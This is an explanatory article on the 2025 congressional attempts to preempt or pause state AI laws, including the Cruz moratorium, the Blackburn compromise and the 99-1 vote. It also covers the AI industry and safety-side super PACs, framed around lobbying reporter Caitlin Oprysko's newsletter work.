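# Caitlin Oprysko on AI super PACs and the 2025 fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

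## Caitlin Oprysko, the Politico Influence newsletter and the terms of the dispute

Caitlin Oprysko is an American journalist who covers lobbying. In 2025 Oprysko wrote Politico Influence, Politico's daily email newsletter about Washington lobbyists. That year, the artificial intelligence industry twice asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate rejected the first attempt 99 to 1 (S&P Global, 2025), and supporters tried again in November and December. Between the two attempts, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a fund for electing politicians friendly to AI, with a reported $100 million (Fortune, 2025). A rival network, Public First, backs candidates who want safeguards.

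The dispute arose because states acted on AI before Washington did. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* describes states leading on AI safety while, in Washington, the White House's wish to see AI companies succeed overshadowed talk of regulating them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted a federal block on state AI laws because it would end "confusing" state and local rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Opponents such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that state and local governments often provide the first protection against a new harm because local officials hear the complaints first. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* includes hiring algorithms and facial recognition in schools among its examples.

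### The reporter and the newsletter

Oprysko comes from the Atlanta area, studied at the University of Georgia and worked on the social media desk of ABC News' Washington bureau. In 2016 Oprysko joined Politico Pro, Politico's service for people who work in policy, as a web producer. On Pro's Legislative Compass team, Oprysko followed an omnibus spending bill, the farm bill and several appropriations bills from introduction to the president's desk. That experience was relevant in 2025, when both attempts to block state AI laws were made through large bills about other things. Oprysko also covered breaking news, including the 2018 midterms and the 2020 election, before moving to the lobbying beat. In March 2026, *Bloomberg hires Oprysko to cover lobbying* (Roush, 2026) cited a report by Lachlan Cartwright of Breaker that Bloomberg News had hired Oprysko for the same beat.

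Politico advertised for a successor the next day. The job notice, Politico's *Influence Reporter*, asked for someone who could "dig through seemingly routine FEC filings and lobbying reports" and come back with a story. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which collects campaign finance reports.)

Each issue of the newsletter consists of mostly short items that open with a phrase in capitals. The January 17, 2025 issue, *Juul turns to Trump alum to lead DC office* (Oprysko and Lippman, 2025), is typical. It leads with the news that the e-cigarette company Juul had hired a former Trump administration health official to run its federal lobbying. It adds, from public disclosures, that Juul's lobbying spending peaked at $4.3 million in 2019 and was only $750,000 in the first three quarters of 2024. Later items include a Justice Department official's remarks on a podcast, anonymous complaints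 from members of the Democratic National Committee, party guest lists that a tipster had sent in, and job moves. The issue closes with long lists of new political committees, new lobbying registrations and lobbying contracts that had ended. Oprysko's email address appears near the top, with a request for tips.

Those columns are easy to skip but sometimes contain news. The January 17 issue has no item on AI policy, but its new registrations include the Data Center Coalition, which signed up to lobby on its own behalf. A year later, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the coalition's members and noted that the coalition had hired lobbyists to lobby the White House during 2025.

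Oprysko had been writing about AI well before then. On May 4, 2023, Oprysko and Lippman opened the newsletter with the American Association of Political Consultants, whose board had voted unanimously to condemn "deep fakes" in campaign advertising. The term covered computer-generated video, stills or audio of a real person that were realistic enough to mislead voters about a candidate, party or issue. The association threatened to sanction members who used them, barred ads containing generative AI from its annual awards, and warned that a disclaimer would not excuse the practice. Larry Huynh, a vice president of the association, told the newsletter that the group did not object to generative AI itself and saw uses for it in small campaigns with little money. The Republican National Committee had just used AI to make a video of a dystopian second Biden term. Oprysko reported this alongside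 Huynh's denial that the new policy had anything to do with any specific piece of content, and did not comment on the timing.

The item shows the method at its simplest, drawing on an announcement, the text of a policy and a phone call to someone who voted for it. The next item in the same issue mentioned a White House meeting that day with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, then summarized and credited a story by two other Politico reporters, Brendan Bordelon and Mohar Chatterjee. They had found that Congress could not agree on what to do about AI, or why, even though this was a rare field in which the companies themselves were asking for rules. By 2025 the companies' position had changed. Axios contrasted OpenAI's position that year with the period when its chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Washington in support of broad regulation.

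No open copy has been found of anything Oprysko wrote in 2025 about preemption or the AI super PACs, so there is no public record of how Oprysko covered the change. The January 17 issue is open in full. Open copies also exist of two other issues from that month, whose lead items cover a lobbying firm founded by two Trump campaign aides (Oprysko and Lippman (2025), in *MAGA moves in on K Street*) and a new director for a litigation finance association (Oprysko and Lippman (2025), in *Litigation funding group gets a new leader*). All three issues predate the fight in Congress. News of that fight must therefore be credited to reporters whose work is open, including some of Oprysko's colleagues. Anthony Adragna, for instance, reported in Politico in September 2025 that Senator Ted Cruz expected the moratorium to return.

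Oprysko's later work on AI is easier to find. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026), a June 2026 story for Bloomberg Law, reported that more than 100 organizations had hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in the first quarter of that year. Many were not focused on a particular bill. Some wanted to sell AI tools to federal agencies. Coretsu, a little-known startup that does this, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in three months, more than any other client except Microsoft. Others wanted to avoid surprises. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Oprysko that a year earlier "companies were lobbying on AI in the abstract." That is a strange description of spring 2025, when a ban on enforcing state AI laws was moving through Congress. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) calls preemption a dominant lobbying subject of that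 year.

Oprysko has no known public position on AI policy. The choice of stories isn't evidence of one, because a lobbying reporter writes about whoever is hiring and spending.

### Preemption and moratorium

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The US Constitution ranks federal statutes above state ones, so Congress can override state laws even without setting a national rule to replace them. In this dispute, a moratorium means barring states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years.

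Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious accidents. If Congress preempts that law, developers no longer have to report to the state, and a federal requirement may or may not replace the state one. Under a moratorium, the state law can remain law, but the state cannot enforce it until the moratorium ends. The first 2025 proposal set a moratorium of ten years.

Lawyers differ on how to distinguish the moratorium from preemption. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* treats the moratorium as one kind of preemption. After the Senate vote, Katherine Forrest first called preemption the flip side of the moratorium on the law firm podcast Paul, Weiss' *The State of US AI Policy*. She then corrected herself, saying it was "the same thing, but it does it in a different way," displacing state laws where the moratorium would have paused their enforcement.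 The distinction matters because a person can want one national standard for AI and still oppose a moratorium that supplies none, so a vote against the moratorium is weak evidence of how a senator would vote on a full federal law.

Most proposals also include exceptions, which create much of the uncertainty. A common one spares "generally applicable" laws, which roughly means laws that were not written specifically for AI. An ordinary fraud statute clearly qualifies, but it is harder to say whether a civil rights law with one clause on automated hiring does. The Institute for Law & AI finds very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means, and concludes that it is often impossible to be certain which state laws would survive a given proposal. This is a problem for advocates of preemption, who cite the exception when critics accuse them of wiping out consumer protection.

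### What the filings leave out

Reporters on this beat work from two sets of public records. One is the lobbying disclosure report, a quarterly filing in which lobbyists list their clients, the issues they lobbied on and the sums involved. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used Anthropic's filings to show that the company spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. Its lobbyists had met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, on issues including military procurement and AI in health care.

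Lobbying filers do not have to disclose which side they took. A company that reports lobbying on "federal preemption of state AI laws" may have argued for it, against it, or for a carve-out that suits its own product. Filers also give one spending total for the quarter, without splitting it by issue. The standard list of issue areas does not include AI. As Tanglis and O'Grady explain, filers pick a broader heading, such as trade or defense, and mention AI in a free-text box. Anyone counting AI lobbying therefore has to search for words, and will miss a data center company that wrote "energy infrastructure."

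Some of a company's influence doesn't appear in its own lobbying report. Bloomberg Government found that in the first preemption fight, companies largely deferred to trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce and the technology group INCOMPAS, so a company could benefit from a campaign that its own report showed little of. Lobbying totals also exclude advertising aimed at voters. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* counts multimillion-dollar ad campaigns among the industry's tools in 2025.

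The January 17 newsletter contains an example of the same problem from another field. Oprysko and Lippman found more than $200,000 for legal work on behalf of the drug company Pfizer in the financial disclosures of Pam Bondi, then the nominee for attorney general. Bondi's lobbying clients were already public, but the Pfizer work was not because it had gone through a law firm affiliated with her lobbying firm. In the same issue, Jennifer Gellie, whose section at the Justice Department enforces the separate law on agents of foreign governments, complained that under the domestic lobbying law "you do not get the same transparency."

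The other set of records covers elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors, spending and remaining cash to the Federal Election Commission. Drawing on those filings, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's main committee raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The story's figure of more than $140 million for the whole network to date comes from the network's own announcement.

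A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may do political work and generally need not name its donors publicly. It may also give money to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor. If an executive gives $1 million to a nonprofit and the nonprofit gives $1 million to a super PAC, the super PAC's election filing will name the nonprofit but not the executive. Both AI networks include a 501(c)(4). The industry side has Build American AI, which Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Lobby Readies Major Ad Blitz to Push for Federal Regulation* (2025) described as shielding its donors from public view. The other side has Public First Action.

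### How much AI lobbying there was in 2025

Tanglis and O'Grady searched House lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers and found 3,570 lobbyists who had reported working on at least one of them in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. A lobbyist with one AI client and a dozen others counts the same as one who worked only on AI, so the number measures how widely AI work had spread among lobbyists better than it measures how much of it they did. Public Citizen, which wants AI regulated, says in its report that the surge "effectively throttled" federal regulation. The count doesn't establish this, because Congress fails to legislate on many subjects and some of the 3,570 were working for unions, universities and advocacy groups.

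Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis in Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Kate Ackley and John Woolley were among the journalists who produced the analysis, which came out three weeks before the news of Oprysko's hiring. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports a similar figure, more than $105 million, but it covers all federal lobbying by 11 large technology companies, on every issue from taxes to antitrust. The two totals probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

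Oprysko later reported $53 million in AI lobbying revenue for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record in the Bloomberg series at the end of that year. The two analyses must have counted differently, so Oprysko's figure can't be used to extend the Bloomberg series.

None of these sums shows how much filers spent on the fight over state laws alone. They do not break down their spending by issue, and the trade associations that did much of the arguing were also lobbying on dozens of other subjects in the same months.

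## The first attempt to block state AI laws, May to July 2025

House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's "big, beautiful" tax bill. The clause surprised people who follow the tech industry and outraged state governments, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on May 14. The full House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

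### The House text

Section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. It then set out the moratorium, which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces in full. For ten years, state and local governments could not have enforced any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The definition of an automated decision system included statistical modeling and data analytics, so a simple formula that scores job applicants could have counted.

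To escape the ban, a law had to have the primary purpose and effect of removing obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures, such as permits, to speed its adoption. It also could not impose a substantive requirement on AI unless the requirement came from federal law or a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. On a literal reading, an ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first condition, because legislators wrote it to protect consumers, not to help AI spread. A defender of the text could answer that such a statute doesn't regulate AI, but then the drafters had little reason to mention generally applicable laws.

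Shortly before the House vote, the drafters also exempted any provision to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty. Even so, Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws on automation that the moratorium would have blocked, from deepfake bans to rules for autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

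### Why the ban became a condition on broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, but a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* explains that industry groups had spent years trying to pass a federal privacy law without finding 60 votes for one.

The difficulty was the Byrd rule, which bars a reconciliation bill from including provisions that don't affect the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to their policy purpose. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought a plain ban on state enforcement was unlikely to survive the rule because it would neither spend nor raise federal money. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had the same doubt in May. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The Senate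 parliamentarian then advises whether the objection is sound, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes, which the sponsors did not have.

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the provision as a condition on spending. His June 5 version dropped the outright ban and added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet service in places that lack it. Roll Call (2025) reported that states would have to pause their AI rules to get the new money. The parliamentarian approved a later draft that called the moratorium a "temporary pause." According to Axios's June 23 newsletter (2025), the draft qualified because individual parts of the section now had an official cost estimate showing a small effect on the budget.

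Senators then disagreed about how much money a state stood to lose. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cruz called the pause voluntary and said it did not touch existing broadband grants. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text put the program's full $42 billion at risk. A Senate Commerce Committee analysis that supports Cantwell's reading gives the example of Utah, to which the federal government had already committed $317 million. On this reading, Utah could not have passed that money on to broadband companies until it certified that it complied with the moratorium, even if it wanted none of the new funds.

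The provision could work only if its condition covered the larger pot of money. Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a large state could turn down to keep its AI laws. The patchwork that the industry complained of would then have survived. The larger pot comes to $840 million per state, which few governors could refuse, and Cantwell expected a moratorium across most of the country. That reading also threatened rural internet service, because states that kept their laws could lose the money for it.

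That threat lost Cruz votes. Many members of both parties who might have accepted a federal AI standard thought tying it to broadband went too far, according to the June 24 newsletter from Axios (2025), and Republican senators who had championed BEAD were working out how that would affect grants in their own states. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that AI companies were split over putting the grants at risk. One company that backed Cruz argued that states would be more careful about "imposing costly AI mandates" if doing so could lose them federal money.

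### The lobbying for the moratorium

The ban was a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Emily Birnbaum and Oma Seddiq of Bloomberg Government. The industry lobbied Congress heavily in the last week of June. Most of the companies spoke through trade associations, but Microsoft put forward its own executive, Fred Humphries, who warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security." On June 25 Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, urged Republicans on X to keep the provision, and Marc Andreessen shared posts supporting it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also backed it that day.

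The White House was friendly to the moratorium but not fully committed to it. White House AI adviser David Sacks called it the "correct small government position," while Vice President JD Vance said he could "go both ways" and doubted it would stay in the bill.

Second-quarter lobbying totals are a poor guide to who was pushing for the moratorium. Among the AI companies that Axios (2025) compared, Anthropic's spending rose most steeply, from $360,000 to $910,000, and its filing listed the AI provisions of the tax bill. But Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted reports that the White House was annoyed with the company for lobbying against it. Andreessen Horowitz's spending rose from $650,000 to $790,000, but its filing also covered digital assets. The campaign group Issue One counted $36 million in federal lobbying, across all issues, by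 eight large technology companies in the first half of the year.

### The opposition

Opponents did much of their work through letters. On May 19, civil rights and consumer organizations called the clause's scope "sweeping" in a letter to House leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025) quoted 141 organizations as saying that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public." That was an overstatement, since federal law would still have applied, but a harmed person could have lost any extra protection a state had added.

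More than 250 state legislators from both parties then joined the opposition in a letter released on June 3, according to *Congress faces opposition from US state lawmakers to moratorium on AI laws* (Whitford, 2025). (The Transparency Coalition's breakdown by party adds up to 520, about twice as many.) In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's office counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. The Republican governors' objections mattered more than the Democrats' because Democrats were going to vote against the tax bill anyway.

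Advocacy groups tried to show that voters cared. Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and Moms Against Media Addiction circulated a petition that had more than 60,000 signatures by June 23. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, brought Republican state legislators from Utah and Tennessee to a press conference and cited a poll in which voters opposed the moratorium by three to one. The Institute for Family Studies, which conducted the poll, had also come out against the moratorium, which is a reason for some caution about the margin.

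Republicans who opposed blocking state AI laws gave varied reasons. Josh Hawley of Missouri cited federalism, saying states should be free to try different rules. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect Nashville's musicians. Mike Davis, an activist on the populist right, feared losing laws in Texas and Florida that conservatives had backed because they believed social media companies were silencing them. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to "innovate," and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said only that ten years "might be a little long."

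Those four senators and all 47 Democrats made 51 votes, a majority for removing the provision. But Cruz needed to win back only one or two of the four. A shorter moratorium could meet Johnson's objection, and an exemption could meet Blackburn's.

### Fifty sets of rules, or none

Supporters first argued that complying with separate state laws would be costly. At a Senate hearing in May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that a national standard would especially help smaller companies. That is plausible, since a large company can spread its legal bills over far more revenue.

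The size of the problem is less clear. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) counted 1,064 AI bills in the 2025 state sessions, but most bills fail. By late May, states had enacted just over 75 AI measures that year, with 26 states passing at least one, according to Axios (2025). Many states were copying one another, which makes compliance much cheaper than if their laws conflicted. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, conceded at a conference that the patchwork of state privacy laws had become "manageable" because the laws shared concepts, but he doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way, IAPP reported.

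Colorado's AI Act, a law against discrimination by automated systems, supports both sides of the preemption debate. Other states were using it as a model, which would have made their laws more alike. But copying can also spread a rule that its first adopter comes to regret. A court later blocked the act's enforcement, and Colorado's own legislators moved to replace it with a narrower law (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

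Supporters also cited competition with China. Lutnick said the ban would help the United States "stay ahead of our adversaries." The argument has some force against state laws on how companies build their most advanced models, where Rossen saw questions of national security. But the House text also blocked rules on the use of AI in insurance decisions and bans on fake campaign videos, and the argument has very little force against those.

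The better-informed opponents of the moratorium didn't defend the patchwork of state laws. "It would be better to have good laws rather than bad laws," Peter Salib, a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, told S&P Global, and better to have one set than fifty, but the moratorium did not offer that. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, told Axios that the real choice was "a patchwork from 50 states against the overwhelming likelihood of nothing." Jackson, a former House member, said the House majority leadership had let it be known that it would block every AI bill, including narrow ones with bipartisan support.

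The industry group TechNet disagreed, predicting that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. Nothing in the House text supported this prediction. The clause set no safety rules for AI companies and no deadline for Congress to write any. It would also have removed the industry's most pressing reason to seek a federal law, which was relief from state laws. On this point the opponents had the stronger case, though they would have needed a different argument against a bill that paired preemption with federal standards.

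### The compromise and Tennessee's voice law

Blackburn made her support conditional on protecting the ELVIS Act, which Tennessee passed in March 2024. According to PYMNTS, the act updated the state's right of publicity, which protects people against unauthorized commercial use of their identity, and added a ban on AI-generated voice impersonations. Tennessee might try to apply the act, for example, to a company selling a tool that clones a Nashville singer's voice without consent.

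Under the House text, the state would probably have failed. The act restricts AI, so it clearly doesn't meet the condition that a law's main purpose be to help AI spread. If the act attached a criminal penalty to the cloning, a prosecution could have gone ahead, but the civil side had no such protection. Even if a court overlooked the purpose condition, it would have had to ask whether the act was generally applicable. The old right of publicity was, since it covers a human impressionist in an advertisement as well as a machine. The new ban on AI impersonation is much harder to describe as generally applicable.

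Cruz's June 25 revision specified that states could still pass "tech-neutral" laws, including ones on intellectual property. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) reported that Cruz insisted the text "does not impact in any way" the ELVIS Act, and that Lindsey Graham of South Carolina was waiting to see whether Cruz and Blackburn could settle the question. Blackburn had privately offered Cruz a simpler fix, obtained by Axios (2025), that would have exempted existing state AI laws. This would have saved the ELVIS Act, but also Colorado's act and the rest, leaving the industry protected only from new laws.

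The deal that the two senators announced on Sunday, June 29 cut the moratorium to five years, tied it to the new $500 million, and exempted some kinds of state law, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. But these laws were exempt only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

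Lawyers and policy analysts immediately disagreed about what that meant. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated the list as a clarification that named some of the generally applicable laws that were already exempt. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the amendment "likely fails" to protect recording artists. The second reading fits the ELVIS Act better. A ban on AI voice impersonation burdens AI by design, so the company in the example would have had a good argument that the burden was disproportionate. Tennessee could have replied that the burden was no greater than the harm required, and might have won. But Blackburn had asked for the law to be safe, and the amendment would have left the state to defend it in court.

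### The collapse and the vote

Blackburn left the deal the next day, saying its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." In the statement that Axios (2025) published, she said that Congress should first pass "federally preemptive legislation," such as the Kids Online Safety Act, so she was not rejecting preemption itself. That night she joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

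The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1, during an all-night session on the tax bill. Cruz voted with the majority to delete his own provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the tax bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

The opposition was much weaker than the margin suggests. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who was delighted by the result, said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked like it might survive. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept backing it, and said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement." Cruz's claim is credible, despite his obvious interest in making it, because a deal that kept Blackburn and satisfied Johnson would have left the opponents short of a majority. Once Blackburn withdrew, the provision's remaining supporters had nothing to gain from going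 on record for it.

Cruz blamed the defeat on China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups." Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he did not mention the Republican governors. The day after the vote, Bloomberg Government reported that state lawmakers were still on guard against another attempt.

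## The super PACs on each side, August 2025 to the 2026 midterms

None of Oprysko's openly available work for Politico covers the AI super PACs. Politico's profile of Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, appeared in July 2026, after Oprysko's reported move to Bloomberg, so there is no good reason to credit Oprysko with it. The profile opens with the two men at the helm of the Death Star, according to *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations*, a discussion-board post that quotes it.

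### Leading the Future

The network's main super PAC, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money and passes some of it to two smaller ones. Think Big spends on Democrats and American Mission on Republicans. An ad must name the committee that paid for it, so with separate committees, ads for a conservative candidate in Texas and a Democrat in Illinois name different sponsors.

Moffatt is a Republican who founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory and worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign. Vlasto is a Democrat who was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and later chief spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz and gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,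 who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, is another backer.

The AI donors took their model, as well as their spokesman, from Fairshake. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who was hard on crypto, and took credit when he lost. It also spent smaller sums on candidates of both parties who were going to win anyway. White (2026) describes this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* as a way to reward loyalty and improve the group's record, and says much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported that the AI donors were drawing on Fairshake's success.

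The ads often have little to do with AI. Before the March 2026 Texas primary, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior." The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the ad never explicitly mentioned AI and came closest with a line about investing in technology to "defeat China." This makes sense if the aim is to gain an ally in Congress, because the ad can appeal to voters on issues they already care about while the candidate still knows who paid for it.

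NBC News reported in October 2025 that the network had irked White House officials, one of whom called it a "slap in the face." The network planned to follow the line of the White House's own AI adviser, David Sacks, but the officials objected to its plans to help Democrats and to Vlasto's past work for Schumer. A bipartisan fund suits the industry because it will need votes from both parties, but such a fund is of no use to a president trying to keep control of Congress.

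The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is run by Nathan Leamer and works mainly on issue advertising rather than elections. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) announced that it would run ads in favor of federal rather than state regulation, and it began with a $10 million campaign. In August 2026 it started another campaign, defending data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

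In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, using a brief from Build American AI, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. The agency wanted people with "left-of-center" audiences, and viewers were not told who was paying. Taylor Lorenz exposed the campaign in WIRED, and The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) called it deceptive. In June the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected Build American AI to fake social media accounts, including one that posed as an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence. Build American AI responded, without denying the connection, that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

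Build American AI also advertises a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to recruit them, or about a dollar a name. The people on the list may well be real, but clicking an ad takes much less conviction than calling a senator.

### Announced money and filed money

Leading the Future's public totals are much larger than the sums in its FEC filings.

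| Date | Total announced by the network | Receipts in FEC filings |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | None yet due |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | About $50 million |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | About $75 million |

Shaw (2026) set out the gap for 2025. The April figure adds the $25 million that the main super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026. The Tech Oversight Project also put the super PAC's receipts at $75 million, which equals the combined gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. So other donors had given very little of the money on file at that point.

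Part of the gap is money that donors have promised but not yet paid. *The Influence Machine* describes the $140 million as "contributions and commitments." If a donor has pledged $20 million and paid half, the network can announce $20 million, but the super PAC reports only the $10 million it has received.

The nonprofit probably accounts for much of the rest. Gifts made directly to Build American AI do not appear in the super PAC's filings, and Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had about $50 million on hand in August. That amount can't safely be added to the $75 million to reach $125 million, because Transformer describes Build American AI as funded by the super PAC, and any money that came from there is already in the $75 million. The nonprofit had also been spending for months by August, and might have raised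 some of its cash after April. The public record therefore shows why the totals differ, but not how much of the difference was pledges and how much was money in the nonprofit.

Adding up every committee's reported receipts would also count transfers twice. When Leading the Future sends $5 million to American Mission, for example, both committees report receiving that $5 million.

### Whether OpenAI is a funder

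OpenAI says that Brockman's gifts are personal, but Leamer, the head of Build American AI, has named OpenAI as a funder. Both statements could be accurate if the company gave to the nonprofit, which does not have to disclose the gift, while its president gave to the super PAC under his own name. Or Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as journalists often do. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* lists OpenAI itself among the founders of the pro-AI super PACs.

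The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its part in creating the network. The evidence that OpenAI executives were involved is fairly strong. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, talked with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before the launch. Lehane had helped launch Fairshake, and he also advised Brockman on political giving, which Brockman has described as serving OpenAI's mission. This doesn't establish that company money went into the super PAC, but it does make "personal" an incomplete description of the gifts.

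Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) goes further, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz together gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. That total covers both sides of the fight over regulation, so it doesn't show what OpenAI gave. Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC in May that Leading the Future's affiliates were hiding whom they paid by routing the money through shell companies.

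### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response to Leading the Future. They aimed to raise $50 million, half of what Leading the Future had announced at launch, and Anthropic provided $20 million toward that goal. The network has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, including one for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. In July 2026 the nonprofit started a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

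The two networks are built in much the same way, so critics of undisclosed money can make the same complaint about both. Anthropic, the largest known donor, announced its own gift, but that does not answer the complaint about other donors. Money given directly to a super PAC is easier to trace. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a July filing showed a $1 million donation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

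Public First also faces suspicion that it serves one AI company against another. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for funding, staff and customers, and disagree about how to govern AI. Anthropic's gift fits its stated views on safety, and it had opposed the moratorium before either network existed. But a company can believe in a rule and also expect it to cost a rival more, and the size of a donation doesn't help separate those motives.

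### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for the most advanced AI models. He then ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, and became Leading the Future's first target. Its spokesperson, Jessie Hunt, told ABC News (2026) that Bores was a "hypocrite" whose policies would undermine American leadership in AI. Bores was campaigning for national safety and privacy requirements. Both sides said they wanted federal rules but disagreed about how strict those rules should be.

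Leading the Future's affiliate had spent more than $2.2 million against Bores by mid-March and more than $8.1 million by the June primary, far more than the network spent on any other candidate.

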